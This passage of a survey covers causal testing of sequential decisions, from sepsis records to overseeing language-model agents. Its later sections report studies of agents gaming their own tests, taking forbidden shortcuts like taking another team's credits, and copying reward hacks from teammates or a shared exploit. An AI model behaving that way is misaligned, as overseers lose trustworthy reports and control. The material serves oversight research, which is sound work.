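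Frequent switching allows comparisons between neighbouring half hours, which are similar in other ways. Shi and colleagues calculate that switching daily instead of half-hourly makes the variance of the estimate about nine times as large if successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 and there are no delayed effects. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) studies how the best schedule depends on delayed effects and correlated errors. It also lists small samples and weak effects as obstacles. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) proposes a framework intended to make tests for such platforms more powerful.

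### Treatment records without randomisation

Since 2018, a series of studies has used the same hospital data to learn how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the aim of reducing deaths within 90 days. Each record has up to 18 four-hour steps. The action at each step is one of 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluids and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors choose doses based on how ill the patient seems, and the record may not contain everything they noticed.

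Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, checked whether this shared set-up can support causal conclusions. They trained a model to predict the probability of each treatment from the patient's recorded state, since the earlier studies with continuous states had not published one. They then weighted each patient by one over the probability of the treatments they received. If the probabilities are right, groups of patients who received different first treatments should have the same weighted averages for age, blood pressure and other characteristics before treatment, which is called covariate balance.

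On patients held out from training, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps (eight hours). When the researchers considered only fluids, which left five actions, it improved balance for four steps. They conclude that either the published studies have a high risk of bias or the check doesn't work on such long records. Either way, they say, the studies can't be called statistically robust.

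There is good evidence that the check doesn't work. The weights multiply together at each step, so if a typical treatment has a probability of 0.3, a patient with 18 steps has a weight of about 2.6 billion. Some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store. Two common remedies made the data look balanced when they might not be. Capping the weights eventually gives every patient the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting. Dividing by the total weight has a similar result when only one patient received a given sequence of treatments, because that patient's weight cancels out.

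The threshold is also too strict. Researchers usually accept a difference between groups of up to 0.25 standard deviations, but Spear and colleagues divide the difference by the standard error, which is much smaller than the standard deviation in a large sample. Even with perfect balance, the absolute difference would then average about 0.8 standard errors, so the data could hardly pass.

A more basic objection to the check is that, if treatment works, the groups should become unbalanced at every step after the first. Suppose a coin flip decides who receives fluids, and fluids raise blood pressure by 10 units four hours later. The probabilities are known exactly and nothing is hidden, but the two groups' blood pressures now differ by 10 units, and correct weighting preserves that difference. The derivation of the check assumes the autonomous null, under which later states carry no information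 about earlier treatments beyond what is in the earlier states. A valid check at a later step would compare patients who had received the same treatments up to that point.

Balance can't rule out a hidden confounder, although Spear and colleagues present it as a test for one. If the treatment probabilities are correct given the recorded variables, they balance those variables even when unrecorded factors also influenced the doctors. The results therefore don't show that the published treatment recommendations are wrong. The narrower criticism still holds, because the studies they review did not run the standard checks for bias, and long records with 25 actions leave very few patients to compare.

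### Known and estimated probabilities

The most reliable of these findings is that walking suggestions in the first HeartSteps trial made people walk more in the next half hour, though this effect faded. Different methods of analysis agree because they all start from the probabilities the software used to choose its actions. An analyst of the sepsis records has to estimate the corresponding probabilities. If each estimate is 10% too high, the product over 18 steps is too high by a factor of 5.6, and the analyst cannot reliably detect the error from the log.

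The ride-hailing experiment falls between the two. The platform's reason for using a rule at a given time was known, so there could be no hidden reason like the doctors'. The finding that the new rule raised income also passed a check on data with no change of rule. But the platform ran the new rule for only half an hour at a time, so the estimate of its effect if used permanently depends on having the right state.

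Even in HeartSteps, randomisation supports only a comparison between sending a prompt and not sending one, so it can't show why the effect faded. To separate tiredness from fading novelty, researchers would have to assign some people to frequent prompts and others to rare ones for several weeks, then send both groups prompts at the same rate. If prompts cause lasting tiredness, the group that had received frequent prompts should then respond less.

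## What influence tests can tell those who oversee AI agents

Many agents are now language models that run commands, edit files and browse websites for users. No published study has applied a controllability test to overseeing a deployed language-model agent, so the uses described here are proposals based on related work.

The closest attempt is *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025). They use benchmark tasks to estimate the conditional mutual information between an agent's action and the state a random number of steps later, given the current state. This produces a score without a false-alarm rate.

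### Deciding what to watch

The share of tests a coding agent's code passes can mislead an overseer if the agent also writes the tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had kept back.

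A useful measure of an agent's work has to respond to the agent's actions, but here the agent could also change the tests used to measure it. An overseer can check for this by testing whether the agent's actions affect the tests, for example their number or the variety of their answers. If they do, the pass rate is a weak independent check, and the overseer needs to monitor the tests as well.

It is riskier to conclude that something does not need watching. As with exogenous variables, the overseer should first check that the log rules out any effect large enough to matter.

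Influence scores might also show which moments to watch. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, a statistically significant difference. The negative value reflects estimation error. Overseers could use such scores to find moments when an agent gains access, without listing them in advance.

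### After an incident

Suppose a server fails shortly after an agent restarts it. If failures follow 6% of restarts and 2% of comparable moments without a restart, and there is no confounding, then restarts raise the risk of failure. At most two of every six failures after a restart would have happened anyway, so restarts caused at least two thirds of them. The true share could be much lower if the agent tends to restart servers that are already failing.

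Rerunning the incident from a saved copy of the system, with and without the action, avoids this problem. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such reruns to predict how a new safety rule would change an agent's behaviour. They considered two rules that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again, but couldn't decide from their log of 7,200 runs whether to adopt either one, because the log contained no refusals. By rerunning only the affected cases, they could decide on both rules with half as many agent calls as a live test.

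The log also has to record when the harm occurred. If it records only that a run ended in harm, nobody can tell whether stopping the agent halfway would have prevented it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, leaving out the timing made the maximum harm they could certify for a rule up to 2.5 times as high.

### Systems that are supposed to be passive

A predictor can change what it predicts even if it can't run commands. If an alarm warns drivers of imminent crashes and they brake in time, its predictions turn out wrong because the drivers heeded them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on this effect, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

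Suppose a news service believes that its recommender reflects readers' interests without changing them. It could choose at random between two suitable articles, record the probabilities, and test whether readers' interests a week later depend on the choice. The search-engine pilot in the previous section added noise to predictions for the same reason.

A result for existing users may not apply to everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

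Language models can also affect their own future training data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that repeated training on generated text changes the text's quality, diversity and political lean, and that the size of these changes depends on the original human text.

### Influence and the incentive to use it

An influence test shows what an agent can change, but not whether it gains anything by doing so. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive to capture the second question. Let U be the utility that the agent maximises, and let U with the subscript X_d be the utility if variable X took the value it would have had after decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

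E_π*[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations].

For example, suppose a recommender maximises clicks and can show a neutral post or a polarising one. Users click the neutral post 30% of the time. The polarising post changes their opinions, and they click it 38% of the time. If they kept the opinions they would have had after the neutral post, they would click the polarising post only 28% of the time. The polarising post is the best choice, and changing opinions raises its click rate, so the recommender has an incentive to control opinions.

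Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. The neutral post then scores higher, by 30% to 28%. The recommender can still influence opinions, but it no longer has an incentive to do so because changing them earns no reward.

They also give a criterion that doesn't require any numbers. It uses the same kind of arrow diagram as the definition of exogenous variables. The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the agent's decision through X to its utility:

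decision → … → X → … → utility.

An influence test can provide evidence about whether an agent's decision affects a variable X, and the definition of the reward often reveals whether X affects the reward. If the decision can't affect X, the agent has no incentive to control it. Finding both links shows only that an incentive is possible, not that it exists or how strong it is. This reasoning also requires a correct causal diagram. An incentive also differs from an intention, a word that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses only for the reasons an agent chose its policy.

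Farquhar and colleagues applied the criterion to their training method, MONA, which rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, but not for what actually happens later. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but wrote better code. MONA doesn't reduce an agent's influence over later states, so an influence test wouldn't detect the improvement. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's estimate.

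In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the incentive directly. They gave ten language models seven computer tasks, such as keeping a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team.

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs in which models used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
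| Permitted and useful | Open | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 0.5% |
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 17.6% |

The presence of a shortcut was therefore a poor guide to whether models would use it. Use also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not use the shortcut in any of the eight conditions, while two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of all cases where it was used.

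### Learners that change their own inputs

Designers sometimes try to keep a learner from exploiting its influence by rewarding only immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built two small "unit tests" to check whether this works. Both tests measure whether a learner with known influence learns to exploit it.

The first is a prediction problem with two targets that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other has no variance at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and lowers the later error by the other target's usual variance. A learner fails if it makes the worse prediction to get data that is easier to predict.

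In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. A learner that considers only the immediate reward should defect.

Simple learners almost always passed both tests, but learners often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. A learner benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so this selection can favour cooperators even though each one learns only from immediate rewards.

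Q-learning, which here estimates each action's average immediate reward, failed the second test in three of five runs without any such selection. The learner couldn't see its previous move. Suppose it alternates between long stretches where it cooperates 95% of the time and equally long ones where it cooperates 5% of the time. About 90% of its cooperative moves then follow cooperation, so cooperating earns −0.10 on average and defecting earns −0.41. Cooperation looks better, although defecting earns more whether the previous move was to cooperate or defect. The previous move is a confounder, like the forecast in the umbrella example.

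Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefit a different learner. This "context swapping" reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of simple learners. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased interest in similar ones. Population-based training made that recommender accurate sooner, but also changed its users' interests faster and further.

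*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) examines the same trade-off mathematically. It shows that a predictor that accounts for its own influence may make less accurate predictions now to make future data less uncertain.

### When the environment is other agents

An agent can also influence other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether cheating spreads between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. It was told not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task it couldn't complete. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

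In most experiments, Vaid planted the record and changed one feature at a time. One experiment varied the number of cheats labelled as accepted, with 78 agents per condition for each model:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid decided what the record contained, so an agent's own inclination to cheat couldn't affect what it saw. The difference between columns therefore measures the effect of seeing a cheat. Not every agent showed this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

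A passive log could exaggerate how much seeing a cheat leads agents to cheat. In teams where the record came from live agents, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap of 90 percentage points is much larger than the 52-point rise in the same model's cheating rate when one accepted cheat was planted. A likely reason is that teammates worked on the same problem. If a problem is easy to cheat on, an agent and its teammates may all cheat without influencing one another. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in other ways.

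The same caution applies to Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled the planted cheater but not which other agents cheated, so the experiment didn't randomise this comparison. Suppose cheating never spread, but half the networks had a problem on which 44% of agents cheated and the other half had one on which nobody did. By chance alone, 97% of agents in the first group would have a cheating neighbour. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour would then cheat, compared with about 1% of the rest, which is close to the real result. Cheating did depend on the problem in the experiment, since nobody cheated on one of the two that Vaid used.

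Other results make it more plausible that cheating spread between agents. On the other problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. But seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, so copying may not explain the whole rise.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind run in which 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems when one found a flaw in the grading software. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. The timing suggests that the agents influenced one another, but nobody randomised which agents saw the exploit. In another incident, agents exchanged ways to cheat on a message board. Cooperative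 AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid's experiments also suggest that overseers should do more than reject cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that later saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

### Why language-model logs are hard to test

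*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) defines an agent's state as all the text it has produced and received so far. Because this state includes past actions, the outcome to test should be something more specific, such as whether a file still exists.

Counting tests don't work on raw text, because two descriptions of the same situation count as different states. Embeddings, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, can help. When Song and colleagues rephrased the descriptions in a grid game, a counting estimate of influence had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for their embedding method. But in a customer-service benchmark, small models got high influence scores by making varied invalid requests, which changed the error messages but nothing useful to the customer.

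Another option is to reduce each state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has confirmed a purchase, which makes counting possible. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this and uses a permutation test to check whether the facts form a complete state. In one environment, the test found no problem in any of 160 testable cases. When the researchers removed the fact about confirmation, it found problems in four of seven cases. A fact the analyst leaves out can still be a confounder.

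Even with simpler states, few situations occur more than once. *GraphACM* (2026) combines equivalent states from repeated runs of the same task, which lets an analyst compare the actions taken in each state. Rerunning the agent from a saved state helps a counting test because it repeats the situation exactly, while more logs from unrelated tasks don't help. If an action raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%, roughly 17 reruns with each action give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But nobody can restore the customers and outside websites that the agent dealt with.

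Agents also tend to make the same choice each time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran 100 tasks ten times each. By the second step, runs had diverged in only 4–6% of tasks for Claude and GPT-5, compared with about half for Llama. Repeating the runs adds little coverage, as with the thermostat. A language model usually draws its words at random, so an operator could record the probabilities and use a randomisation test. This test is valid but weak. If the agent takes the alternative action 1% of the time, the test needs about 25 times as many steps as it would if both actions were equally likely. Having software choose at random between two actions that the overseer considers equally safe would be more efficient.

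Rare but severe effects are hard to detect from logs. If a cleanup command destroys data once in 1,000 uses, a log with 500 uses has a 61% chance of containing no loss. Tests based on average effects will almost certainly miss the danger. A sequential test can keep running as the log grows, but it can't detect the danger until losses occur. It is more useful to check the command's permissions and try it in a sandbox under unusual conditions.

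A rare action that reliably causes harm is easier to detect. Suppose an agent uses a command once in 10,001 steps, and the only data loss in the log comes immediately afterwards. An exact test gives a p-value of 1/10,001, provided the analyst chose that command and outcome in advance and nothing else links them.

No test can find an effect on something the log doesn't record, such as a decision a customer makes weeks later because of an agent's email. A Markov test won't reveal that a variable is missing unless that variable affects something in the log. Randomising the action helps only if somebody also collects the later outcome and links it to the original action.

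Vaid did this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. A log that ended after the first problem would have shown neither result.
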